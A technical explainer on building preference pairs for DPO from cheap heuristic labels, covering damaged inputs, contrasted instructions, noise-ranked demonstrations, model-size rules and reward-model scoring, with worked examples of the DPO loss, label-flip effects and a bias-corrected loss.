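# Choosing useful preference pairs from noisy heuristic labels, and when a quality ordering can be trusted

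## Preference pairs, heuristic labels and what training does with them

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, label one response in each pair as better, and train the model to make that response more likely relative to the other. Originally, people read both responses and labeled them, which is slow. Even a machine judge costs money at scale. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of scoring the responses in one open training recipe with GPT-4o at about 10,000 US dollars. A cheaper option is to skip the judging and use a rule of thumb to label one response as better.

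Two models answer a school maths question about how many pencils Mara has left after buying five boxes of 12 and giving away 17. The three-billion-parameter model correctly answers 43. A one-billion-parameter model from the same family adds the 17 instead of subtracting it and answers 77. A script labels the larger model's answer "better" and the smaller model's "worse" based only on model size, without checking the arithmetic. The labels are right for this question, but if the larger model gets the next one wrong and the smaller one gets it right, the script will still label the wrong answer "better". Geng and colleagues built training data this way and call the rule noisy for this reason, though an 8-billion-parameter model they trained on such pairs still got better at school maths.

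The pencil question with its two answers is a *preference pair*, which is a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (the *chosen* response) and one as worse (the *rejected* response). The mark is a *heuristic label* because it comes from a general rule and nobody judged this particular pair. Heuristic labels can be checked against *trusted labels*, which come from a standard such as an answer key for maths, a program that verifies results, or careful human judgment. *Ordering accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the chosen response is better by the stated standard, and the *noise rate* is one minus that share.

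Suppose, with invented figures, that out of 100 questions both models solve 48, both fail 17, only the larger solves 28 and only the smaller solves 7. The 35 pairs with exactly one correct response are *separable*, and the size rule orders 28 of them correctly, which gives an ordering accuracy of 80% and a noise rate of 20%. The other 65 pairs are ties, so the answer key can't be used to check their labels. One response may still be better, for example because its working is clearer, or there may be no real difference.

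It also matters which pairs are mislabeled. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) considers both this pattern and one in which labels are wrong more often when the two responses are closer in quality. The second pattern seems more plausible for most heuristics, because a rule that usually holds is most likely to fail when the responses are nearly equal.

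### The Bradley–Terry model and the DPO loss

Training needs some link between how good two responses are and which of them a judge will pick. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r^*(x,y)$, a number for its quality that nobody observes directly. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

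$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\succ$ stands for "is preferred to" and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference in reward counts. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. So a judge who follows the model will quite often pick the worse of two close responses, and the model treats this as ordinary behaviour. Heuristic labels do not arise like that. The size rule gives the same verdict on the same two models however far apart their responses are, which means that the assumption behind the training loss is already false for these labels, quite apart from any shift that wrong ones cause in where training settles.

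The loss in question comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a method known as DPO. The older procedure had two stages: fit a separate reward model to the labels, then use reinforcement learning to raise the model's reward while a penalty keeps it close to a reference model. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss, which a developer can minimise directly on the labelled pairs. Some algebra makes this possible. The penalised problem has an exact solution, in which the best model $\pi$ reweights the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by the exponential of the reward:

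$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can afford to compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between them, so it cancels. What remains is a probability for the label in terms of the model's own outputs, and the DPO loss is its negative logarithm, averaged over all pairs. For one pair it is

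$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m=\beta\,\big[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\rho(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the log-probability ratio of a response to the reference. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, produces $y$ in answer to $x$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from just before preference tuning, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns to imitate given responses. The constant $\beta$ sets how firmly training ties the model to the reference, and Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default. Logarithms are natural ones.

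### External and implicit margin

The quantity $m$ in the loss is the *implicit margin*, which is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, using the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. Because $Z(x)$ has cancelled, the margin can be computed from the two models alone, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that this takes only forward passes, with no gradients. The *external margin* is the difference between the scores that an outside judge gives the two responses. The judge can be a separately trained reward model or a language model prompted to grade them. *Less is More* (2025) compares the two margins as different ways of measuring the same pair.

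The external and implicit margins are easy to confuse because papers call both of them "reward margin". The external margin estimates the quality gap, or how much better the chosen response is, and is negative when the judge scores the rejected response higher. The estimate can be bad, but it doesn't change while the model trains. The implicit margin measures how far training has moved the model towards the label, and is negative when the model has moved away from it. Before the first step the model and its reference are identical, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and every pair has an implicit margin of zero, including the pair of 43 and 77.

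### One training step, with the label right and with it wrong

Suppose that, partway through training, the log-probability ratio to the reference is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The model is then about seven times as likely as the reference to produce the chosen response, and about a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit margin is $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474$.

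The gradient gives the direction and size of the next update. In terms of the implicit margin $m$, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ scales this pair's update, and here it is $\sigma(-0.5)=0.378$. Swapping the label on the same two responses changes the implicit margin to −0.5, raises the loss to 0.974, and reverses the direction of the update, which now has a weight of 0.622. A copy of the pair with the wrong label therefore has 1.65 times the weight of a copy with the right label, and this ratio grows as $e^m$.

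| Size of implicit margin | Loss, label agrees with model | Weight, label agrees | Loss, label contradicts model | Weight, label contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |

DPO therefore updates the model most strongly on pairs whose labels contradict it. This is useful when the model is wrong, but the update is just as strong when the label is wrong, because the formula doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Liang and colleagues call the weighting risky for this reason. Removing the weight can also cause problems. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without it can make the model degenerate, and their sample outputs on Reddit posts consist largely of the word "when" repeated.

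The problem gets worse as training goes on. At the start every pair has weight one half, so with a noise rate of 20% the wrong labels supply 20% of the total weight. If the model later orders every pair correctly with a margin of 2, the wrong labels supply about 65% of the weight, by the figures in the table. At a margin of 4 they supply about 93%. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that, when labels flip at a constant rate, the flipped labels increasingly dominate the gradient late in training and DPO tends to memorise them. Near the start, however, they conclude that down-weighting suspicious pairs throws away more good signal than noise.

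Liang and colleagues prove that high loss is a poor way to identify wrong labels in DPO until the model has nearly converged. Consider a correctly labelled pair and a wrongly labelled pair in a dataset with 30% label noise, where the true preference in both is 60 to 40. The correctly labelled pair is certain to have the lower loss only if the model's preference probabilities are within 4 percentage points of the values that training on the noisy data moves them towards. If the true preferences are 95 to 5, the limit is 18 points.

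The loss also depends only on the difference between the two ratios. Values of −1 and −6 give the same margin of 0.5 as +2 and −3, although in the first case the chosen response has become less likely than it was at the start. This effect, called likelihood displacement, happens in practice, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) links it especially to pairs of very similar responses.

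### Correct pairs and informative pairs

A pair is correct if the chosen response is better by the trusted standard, and informative if training on it improves the model. Unlike correctness, informativeness depends on the model being trained. Zhang and colleagues find that a pair that helps one model can harm another.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that correctly labelled pairs can differ considerably in their value for training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, using pairs in which the chosen program had passed an execution check and the rejected program had failed at least one unit test, so every label was correct by that standard. For the 14-billion-parameter model, they gradually replaced failed programs from a model of its own size with failed programs from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and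 the success rate on held-out problems rose from 59.7% to 63.3%. When the rejected response was gibberish of matching length, the pairs added little beyond what further training on the chosen programs alone would give. A working program is plainly better than gibberish, but the model presumably had nothing left to learn from the comparison.

Wide gaps can be useless, but the narrowest gaps are not necessarily best. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that must return the largest number in a list. A rejected program that returns the smallest number fails at the main task. One that returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, fails only when all the numbers are negative. In their analysis, each pair pushes the model along the difference between the features of its two responses, and that difference may be small for a near miss like the second program. A pair's contribution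 therefore depends on both its gradient weight and whether moving the model in that direction is useful.

Researchers disagree about which pairs are best. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) treats the hardest pairs, those with the smallest implicit reward margins, as the most valuable. *Less is More* gives low priority to any pair with a small margin on even one of its measures. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports that difficult pairs slow training and weaken the preference signal, but argues that they are still informative if training handles them properly.

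Difficult pairs cause concern largely because their labels may be less trustworthy. *TUR-DPO* (2026) allows that a judge may mislabel hard items more often. Zhu and colleagues split 128 human-labelled dialogue pairs in half by how far a model not trained on preferences already ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. A reward model agreed with the human label on 82.8% of the well-separated pairs (53 of 64) and 59.4% of the others (38 of 64). The second figure is hard to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. The split also used the human labels, so part of the gap may only reflect that two models tend to agree with the human labels on the same pairs.

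*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives a firmer result for a single label. If the true margin $d$ is known, and the label is equally likely beforehand to point the right way or to have been reversed, the lowest achievable error rate in telling which is $1/(1+e^{|d|})$ under Bradley–Terry. This is 1.8% at a margin of 4, 37.8% at 0.5 and 50% at zero. The gradient weights of the agreeing labels in the table have the same values because they follow the same formula. Among pairs whose labels agree with a well-trained model, those that still have large gradient weights are therefore the ones for which a reversed label would be hardest to detect.

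The limit applies to what can be learned from one label and the margin, and a second source of evidence can overcome it. For example, a model halfway through training may have an implicit margin near zero between the answers "43 pencils" and "77 pencils", while the answer key shows which answer should rank higher.

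## How pairs are ordered without a human judge

For most heuristic pairs, the developer decides which response will be labeled worse before either is generated. The developer puts that response at a disadvantage, for example by blurring the photograph the model has to describe or by giving the prompt to a smaller model, and a script labels it as worse without evaluating it. The label is correct only if the disadvantage made that particular response worse than the other. Four of the five constructions below work this way. In the fifth, a reward model scores the responses.

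### Damaged inputs

For models that answer questions about images, a developer can order a pair of answers by damaging the image. *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called SeVa. The model answers the same question about the original image and an altered copy, and SeVa treats the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected. The only filter drops pairs with identical answers, about half of them, so 16,000 image-question pairs leave about 8,000 preference pairs. The same model then trains on these pairs with DPO, with the original image in the prompt for both answers.

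Ranking the answer from the original image above the answer from the altered one is right if the alteration makes the model answer worse. This fails when the alteration leaves the part of the image the question is about intact. For example, if the question is who wrote a book and the author's name is legible on both versions of the cover, the model may give the bare name once and a full sentence the other time. The two answers say the same thing in different words, so the pair passes the filter but its label is arbitrary. The label can even be backwards, for example if a random crop enlarges a name that the model misread in the full image.

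Zhu and colleagues tried several alterations on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the table, MM-Vet is a test with open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 grades, MMBench is multiple choice, and POPE consists of questions about whether particular objects are in the picture.

| Alteration behind the rejected answers | MM-Vet | MMBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before preference training) | 30.5 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
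| Random flip | 33.7 | 64.4 | 86.7 |
| Random crop and resize | 33.8 | 65.5 | 86.8 |
| Weak diffusion noise | 37.2 | 65.6 | 86.7 |
| Strong diffusion noise | 34.6 | 65.2 | 86.6 |

Randomly flipping images gave nearly half of the largest gain on MM-Vet and almost all of the largest gain on POPE, which is odd because a mirrored photograph shows everything the original does. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that flipping makes text and objects harder to recognise. This is credible for their data, because the training questions come from two collections about text in images, and mirrored lettering is hard to read. Consistent with this, MM-Vet's text-reading score rose from 21.9 to 26.4.

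SeVa's gain may not come from ordering answers correctly by quality. Its trained models write longer answers on MM-Vet, and GPT-4 may reward the extra detail. Training may also have made the model more consistent. When the researchers sampled answers with more randomness, GPT-4 compared them with each model's own default answer and rated the trained model as more consistent than the untrained one at every setting they tried. A useful control would be to pair two sampled answers to the same undamaged image and choose the preferred one at random. Any gain that remained could not come from the ordering.

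Adding noise steps raised the MM-Vet score only up to a peak somewhere between 500 and 800 steps, although the implicit margin reached in training grew with the number of steps. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding, with gibberish as the rejected response, that a pair whose label is almost certainly correct can still be of little use for training.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, keep the idea of damaged images but aim the damage, and they also improve the chosen answer. For one set of pairs they use the model's attention map to find the region of the image that it relies on. The rejected answer comes from an image with that region partly erased, and the chosen answer comes from the full image with a crop of the region added. For another set, the rejected answer comes from an image with random noise, and the chosen answer comes from the clean image under a modified decoding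 rule. At each step the model picks the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the scores

$$(1+\lambda)\,z_{\text{clean}}-\lambda\,z_{\text{noisy}},$$

where $z_{\text{clean}}$ and $z_{\text{noisy}}$ are its token scores given the clean and the noisy image, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Tokens that the model would favour even without a proper view of the image lose ground to tokens that depend on seeing it. A further restriction to tokens that are plausible given the clean image keeps the text coherent.

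Targeted erasure should leave fewer arbitrary labels than a flip, because the answer usually depends on the erased region. It fails when the model attends to the wrong region, because the erasure then removes nothing the answer depends on. The filter is also stricter than SeVa's. Both answers must be fluent, as measured by perplexity (how improbable the text is under the model), and the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model must fall within a set range. Neither condition tests whether the chosen answer is correct.

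Zhang and colleagues report that their method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score from 85.1 to 87.4. Ordinary DPO on human-corrected pairs from the dataset that supplied their prompts reached 86.4, and training on the noise pairs alone, which are the closest to SeVa, reached 85.8. They did not include SeVa in their benchmark comparison, and they changed the training loss along with the pairs, so it's hard to say how much the better-targeted damage contributed.

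They also argue that the model should write both answers itself, on the grounds that DPO's gradient vanishes when the reference model would never produce the chosen answer. This can't be true at the start of training, when every pair has a gradient weight of one half, however improbable its answers. The argument applies only once the trained model gives a high probability to an answer that is very unlikely under the reference model.

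Another approach is to damage the response instead of the input. In *Self-supervised Preference Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) delete key phrases from a response and train the model to recognise how many are missing. They assume that each deletion makes the response worse, which is wrong when the deleted phrase is a false claim. They use this task only as an extra loss on top of human-labelled pairs. Adding it raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a dialogue dataset from 59.3% to 62.1%, but this is little evidence of how well deletions would work as the only source of labels.

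### Contrasted instructions

A developer can handicap a text-only model through its instructions, since there is no image to damage. In *Alignment, Simplified*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) do this with base models, which have had no instruction tuning or preference training. For each query, the model first describes how a helpful agent and a harmful agent would behave. It then answers the query twice, once with each description in the prompt, and the researchers treat the answer given with the helpful description as the better one. For writing tasks, they instead contrast a creative agent with a "dull and boring" one, and for maths, they contrast working step by step with giving the answer directly.

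The order is right if the model follows the description and doing so changes the quality of the answer in the intended direction. Base models often don't follow such instructions, so the method, AlignEZ, removes pairs whose embeddings, the numbers the model uses to represent each answer, are too similar. Adila and colleagues cite earlier work that links such filtering to less likelihood displacement. The filter catches pairs in which the instruction made no difference, but not those in which it had the opposite effect. For example, the maths version of the rule would rank a correct "43" with no working below a tidy derivation that ends in 77 as an answer to the pencil question.

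To check the order, a separate reward model scored both answers. It gave the helpful answer the higher score in 55.8% to 71.8% of pairs, depending on the model and the task. If the reward model is taken as the standard, the noise rate is between 28% and 44%. The 55.8% came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on red-teaming prompts, which try to draw out harmful content. An agent told to be helpful may well comply with those prompts, so the instruction is ambiguous for this task. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 71.8% on the same task but did worse than the smaller model on maths and coding (62.0% against 69.9%), so a more capable model does not reliably give a less noisy order.

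The ordering also weakened as the researchers generated more pairs. The answers became less diverse, and the difference in reward between helpful and harmful answers shrank. The researchers conclude that generating such pairs in bulk for DPO would probably be counterproductive.

AlignEZ adjusts the model's internal activations while it answers, rather than training it with DPO. It subtracts the embedding of each harmful answer from that of its helpful partner, uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions of these differences, and shifts the activations along them. Swapping the two answers in a pair only reverses the sign of one difference. The decomposition still finds the same directions, up to a sign that is arbitrary anyway, whereas DPO depends on which answer is labeled as better. The reported improvement over the base models (wins exceeded losses by 7.2 percentage points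 on average) is therefore not evidence that DPO would work with labels this noisy.

### Added noise

The most thorough study of a degradation rule comes from imitation learning, in which a robot or game-playing program learns from recorded demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, wanted a program to outperform its demonstrator without anyone ranking the demonstrations. Their method, D-REX, has these steps:

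1. Train a policy, the program's rule for choosing actions, to copy the demonstrations.
2. Run the policy repeatedly, replacing each action with a random one with probability $\epsilon$, for several values of $\epsilon$.
3. Rank every run above all runs with a higher $\epsilon$, and treat runs with the same $\epsilon$ as ties.
4. Fit a reward model to the ranked pairs, with a loss of the same form as Bradley–Terry.
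5. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning to maximise that reward.

This scheme produces many ordered pairs from a few demonstrations. For simulated robots, the researchers used 20 noise levels with 5 runs each, which gives 4,750 ordered pairs of runs. They applied no filter beyond their treatment of ties.

The rule works only if the copied policy is clearly better than random and its performance falls as noise rises. Brown and colleagues tested the second condition on two simulated robots and seven Atari games by plotting the average score against $\epsilon$. With little noise, the copied policy scored about as well as the average demonstration. The score then fell almost steadily to the level of random play at $\epsilon=1$. These curves are averages over 5 or 20 runs per noise level, so they support the order between levels. When two single runs at neighbouring levels are compared,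 the noisier one can still score higher.

They also give a theoretical argument for the fall. Suppose the copied policy picks the best action with probability $\beta$ at every step, and random actions are almost never the best ones. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes is

$$T\,\big(1-\beta(1-\epsilon)\big).$$

With $\beta=0.8$ and 1,000 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 200 without noise, 400 at $\epsilon=0.25$, 600 at $\epsilon=0.5$ and 1,000 at $\epsilon=1$. On long runs the actual count stays close to the expected one, so the order by number of mistakes is nearly certain. However, the derivation assumes that the steps are independent and counts all mistakes equally, even though one bad action at the edge of a cliff can do more harm than a hundred on open ground.

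Another set of proofs concerns how much a correct ranking narrows down the possible reward functions. Many reward functions can explain why one behaviour is the best, and a full ranking of behaviours never leaves more of them possible than knowing only the best behaviour does. If each correctly ordered pair, drawn at random, rules out half of the remaining wrong reward functions, then $k$ pairs remove all but a fraction $1/2^k$, and seven pairs remove 99%. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can draw such pairs in practice, because that would require the true reward. Label noise also weakens the argument. At a noise rate of 20%, seven independent labels are all correct only 21% of the time, and a single wrong label, taken as a hard constraint, would rule out the true reward function.

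D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks, counting the best of three training runs for each. On Pong, the exception, the final policy averaged −9.5 points, while the demonstrations averaged 3.7 and a policy that only copied them averaged 8.6. The final score alone doesn't show whether the ranking or a later step failed.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX throws away the size of the differences. Take three runs with rising noise levels and rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. If the outer two rewards are fixed, the part of the loss that depends on the middle one is

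$$-\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)-\log\sigma(r_2-r_3),$$

which is smallest when $r_2$ lies exactly halfway between $r_1$ and $r_3$. The noise levels do not appear in the expression. A run with 1% noise therefore gets pushed to the same midpoint between 0% and 100% as a run with 50% noise. A real reward model can't place each run freely, because similar situations have to receive similar rewards, so this describes the pull of the loss more than the exact result. But the same pull exists in DPO, where a narrow win and a wide one enter the loss in the same way.

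Chen and colleagues measured how the performance of trained policies changed with noise in ten environments. An S-shaped curve fitted the results with an average $R^2$ (the share of variation that a curve explains) of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for the spacing implied by D-REX. Their alternative to D-REX estimates this curve for each task and fits the reward model to the curve's values instead of only the ranking. It also replaces the copied policy with one from a more robust learning method. On three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, the resulting rewards correlated with the true rewards at 0.94 to 0.97. The correlations for D-REX were 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 respectively.

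That comparison mixes two problems, the copied policy and D-REX's loss, which the researchers' cross-checks help to separate. On Hopper, the copied policy was the problem, because D-REX's loss reached 0.88 with runs from the better policy, while the new loss fell to −0.05 with runs from the copied one. On Ant, the loss seems to have been the problem, because with runs from the better policy the new loss reached 0.97 and D-REX's only 0.20. Neither result counts against the order itself, since the S-shaped curves also fall as noise rises.

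A year later, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) objected to this order in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, pointing out that noise only hurts at moments that matter. If a robot stands idle for the first two seconds, a run with random actions during that time can be just as good as a cleaner one. Random behaviour is also not the worst behaviour. A simulated cheetah that is meant to run forward goes nowhere on average if it acts at random, but scores lower if it runs backward. However much noise D-REX adds, its ranking contains few examples of consistently wrong behaviour, such as running backward.

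### Model strength

To get more systematic failures, Chen and colleagues trained weaker policies instead of adding noise, for example by giving the networks fewer layers. They ranked the resulting behaviour by the number of layers, from one to five. On HalfCheetah, the correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.98, compared with 0.94 for their earlier noise-based method. On Ant, it was 0.82, compared with 0.97 for the earlier method.

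Another variant weakened the policies with a penalty that pushes many of a network's weights towards zero, but the assumed order was wrong. The policy with a penalty strength of 100 was ranked last but performed well, as did the one with a strength of 1, while the one with a strength of 10 acted at random. A stronger penalty does not always make a policy worse, and this error would have gone unnoticed without the true reward.

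For language models, the size rule from the pencil question is applied to every prompt in a dataset. Using two models from the same family presumably keeps the answers similar in format and tone, so they differ mainly in ability. The basic rule does not filter the pairs. Cai and colleagues also took rejected programs from a small model, but they ran every program first, which makes their method a form of label-assisted selection.

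The assumption is that a model with the better average also gives the better answer to the prompt at hand. Benchmark averages constrain this less than one might expect. Let $p$ be the share of questions that the larger model solves, $q$ the share that the smaller one solves, and $s$ the share that exactly one of them solves. The ordering accuracy on separable pairs is then

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{p-q}{2s}.$$

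In the invented example with 100 questions, the larger model solved 76 and the smaller one 55, with 35 separable pairs, which gives the 80% accuracy mentioned earlier. If the two models' successes were independent, there would be about 47 separable pairs and the accuracy would drop to 72%. With the same two averages, the accuracy could be as low as 65% if each model solved every question the other failed, or as high as 100% if the smaller model solved nothing that the larger one missed. So a developer can't calculate the noise rate from leaderboard scores and has to measure it on questions with known answers.

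The rule of preferring the larger model's response fails on any prompt where size is no advantage. For example, both models may know the capital of France, but the larger one may add three unnecessary paragraphs to its answer. The rule will also be wrong wherever the larger model has a recurring fault that the smaller one lacks. These errors are worse than scattered ones because they all push training in the same direction.

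### Scored samples

If a reward model is available, the developer can build pairs from a single model's responses. That model produces $n$ responses to a prompt, with some randomness so that they differ, and the reward model scores each one. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring response the rejected one. A prompt yields no pair if all the scores are equal, and the developer can filter more strictly by requiring a minimum external margin.

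Here the order is right if the reward model's errors are small compared with the real differences between the samples. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring samples helps. Suppose that quality varies among the samples along a bell curve, and that the reward model adds an independent error with the same spread. It would then correctly order two randomly drawn samples 75% of the time, the highest and lowest of four about 89% of the time, and the highest and lowest of eight about 96% of the time.

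This procedure selects for the reward model's error as strongly as for quality. In the same example with eight samples, the chosen response is on average two standard deviations better than the rejected one, and the reward model's error also favours it by two standard deviations. Training mostly averages out random error. But if the reward model is biased towards long answers, nearly every chosen response will be longer than its partner, and DPO will train the model to write longer answers as well as better ones. When all eight samples are correct, length may be the only difference between them. Drawing more samples makes the problem worse, because they are more likely to include a response that exploits the bias. Even when the label is correct, the pair with the largest score gap may not be the best one to train on.

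The five constructions compare as follows.

| Construction | Assumption behind the order | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged input | The model answers worse when its input is worse | The damage misses what the question is about, and the answers differ only in wording |
| Contrasted instructions | The model follows both instructions, and the "bad" one lowers quality | The model ignores the instruction, or the "bad" version happens to be correct |
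| Added noise | More random actions mean worse behaviour | The noise falls on moments that do not matter |
| Model strength | The model that is better on average is better on this prompt | The smaller model is right where the larger one is wrong |
| Scored samples | The reward model's errors are small beside the real differences | The extreme scores reflect a bias, such as a taste for length |

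## What theory says about an ordering that is right only on average

All five constructions mislabel some pairs. Whether a model can still learn the right order depends on how many labels are wrong, and even more on whether the errors follow a pattern. The easiest case to analyse is the one in which labels are reversed at random.

### Random flips

Suppose that a judge marks response A as better than response B with probability $p$, and that chance then reverses the label with probability $\eta$, whatever the pair. A ends up with the better mark if the judge favoured it and no flip followed, or if the judge favoured B and a flip did follow. The probability of this is

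$$q=(1-\eta)\,p+\eta\,(1-p)=\tfrac12+(1-2\eta)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

Label flips multiply the preference probability's distance from one half by $1-2\eta$. While $\eta$ is below one half, $q$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$, so the labels still favour the better response on average. Liang and colleagues prove that DPO at its optimum reproduces $q$ instead of $p$. The trained model therefore orders the responses correctly but underestimates the probability that the better one is preferred.

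With $p=0.8$ and a flip rate of 20%, $q$ is 0.68. The log-odds fall from $\log\frac{p}{1-p}=1.386$ to $\log\frac{q}{1-q}=0.754$. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds equal the difference in reward, so they are also the implicit margin at which training settles.

| Flip rate | Observed preference when the true one is 0.80 | Fitted log-odds | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 1.386 | 1 |
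| 10% | 0.74 | 1.046 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.754 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.490 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.241 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.53 | 0.120 | 100 |

Label flips shrink wide gaps by a larger fraction than narrow ones. At a flip rate of 20%, a nearly even preference loses 40% of its log-odds, while the log-odds of a 99% preference fall from 4.60 to 1.35, a loss of 71%. Fitted log-odds cannot exceed 1.386, because even a certain preference shows up in only 80% of the labels.

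The last column of the table is $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, a factor that comes from Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*. They analyse a simplified model with fixed features and $d$ trainable parameters, and assume that the responses in the data cover those features well. With a loss corrected for flips, the estimation error after $n$ pairs is then of the order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\eta}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

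At a flip rate of 20%, the signal is 0.6 times as strong, so the sampling error must also shrink to 0.6 times its size, which takes $1/0.6^2\approx 2.8$ times as many pairs. This factor is exact only for near ties. For a pair with $p=0.8$, flips also make the labels more variable, and estimating $p$ takes 3.8 times as many. Either increase is modest when scripted labels cost almost nothing, but at a flip rate of 45% the factor for near ties is 100, which is no longer modest.

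This arithmetic requires something to average over, but applying a heuristic to the same pair again only repeats the label. The averaging has to happen across different pairs that the model represents similarly, so that right labels on other subtraction problems outweigh a wrong label on the pencil question.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, work out when that happens. They suppose that prompts fall into two clusters in the model's internal representation, that one answer is right for one cluster and the opposite answer for the other, and that training stops early. If $N$ is the number of training pairs and the clusters are far enough apart, the model orders nearly all new pairs correctly as long as the flip rate stays below

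$$\frac12-C\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}},$$

where $C$ is smaller for tighter clusters. Going from 1,000 pairs to 100,000 makes the gap to one half about eight times smaller. At exactly one half the model does no better than chance on average, however much data it has.

Im and Li found that the clustering assumption held well for Llama-3.1-8B on statements about a model's character traits, which the model endorses or rejects with a single token. But open-ended answers to varied prompts are unlikely to form two distinct clusters, so the theorem is better evidence that random flips can average out than that they will at any particular dataset size.

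### A loss that removes the bias

If the flip rate is known, a developer can correct for it in the loss. Write $\ell^+$ for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and $\ell^-$ for the loss on the same pair with the label reversed. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues look for a loss whose average over the flips equals the loss on the true label. Try a combination $a\,\ell^+ + b\,\ell^-$. With probability $1-\eta$ the label is right, and with probability $\eta$ the two losses trade places, so the average comes out right only if

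$$(1-\eta)\,a+\eta\,b=1 \quad\text{and}\quad \eta\,a+(1-\eta)\,b=0.$$

The left-hand equation keeps the whole of the loss on the true label, and the right-hand one cancels the loss on the false label. Solving them gives

$$\hat{\ell}=\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell^+-\eta\,\ell^-}{1-2\eta}.$$

The earlier pair, with an implicit margin of 0.5, had an ordinary DPO loss of 0.474 with the right label and 0.974 with the wrong one. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected losses are 0.307 and 1.141. Their weighted average is $0.8\times0.307+0.2\times1.141=0.474$, the same as the loss on clean labels. Ordinary DPO averages 0.574 at the same flip rate.

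The correction adds the same constant to every pair's weight in the gradient, without identifying which labels are wrong. Since $\ell^- - \ell^+$ is the implicit margin $m$, the corrected loss is $\ell^+-\frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}m$, and the added constant is $\frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}$. When 20% of labels are wrong, the constant is one third, which raises the weight from 0.378 to 0.711 if the label is right and from 0.622 to 0.956 if it is wrong. Because there are four right labels for each wrong one, the net weight towards the true order is $0.8\times0.711-0.2\times0.956=0.378$, the same as with clean labels, compared with only 0.178 under ordinary DPO.

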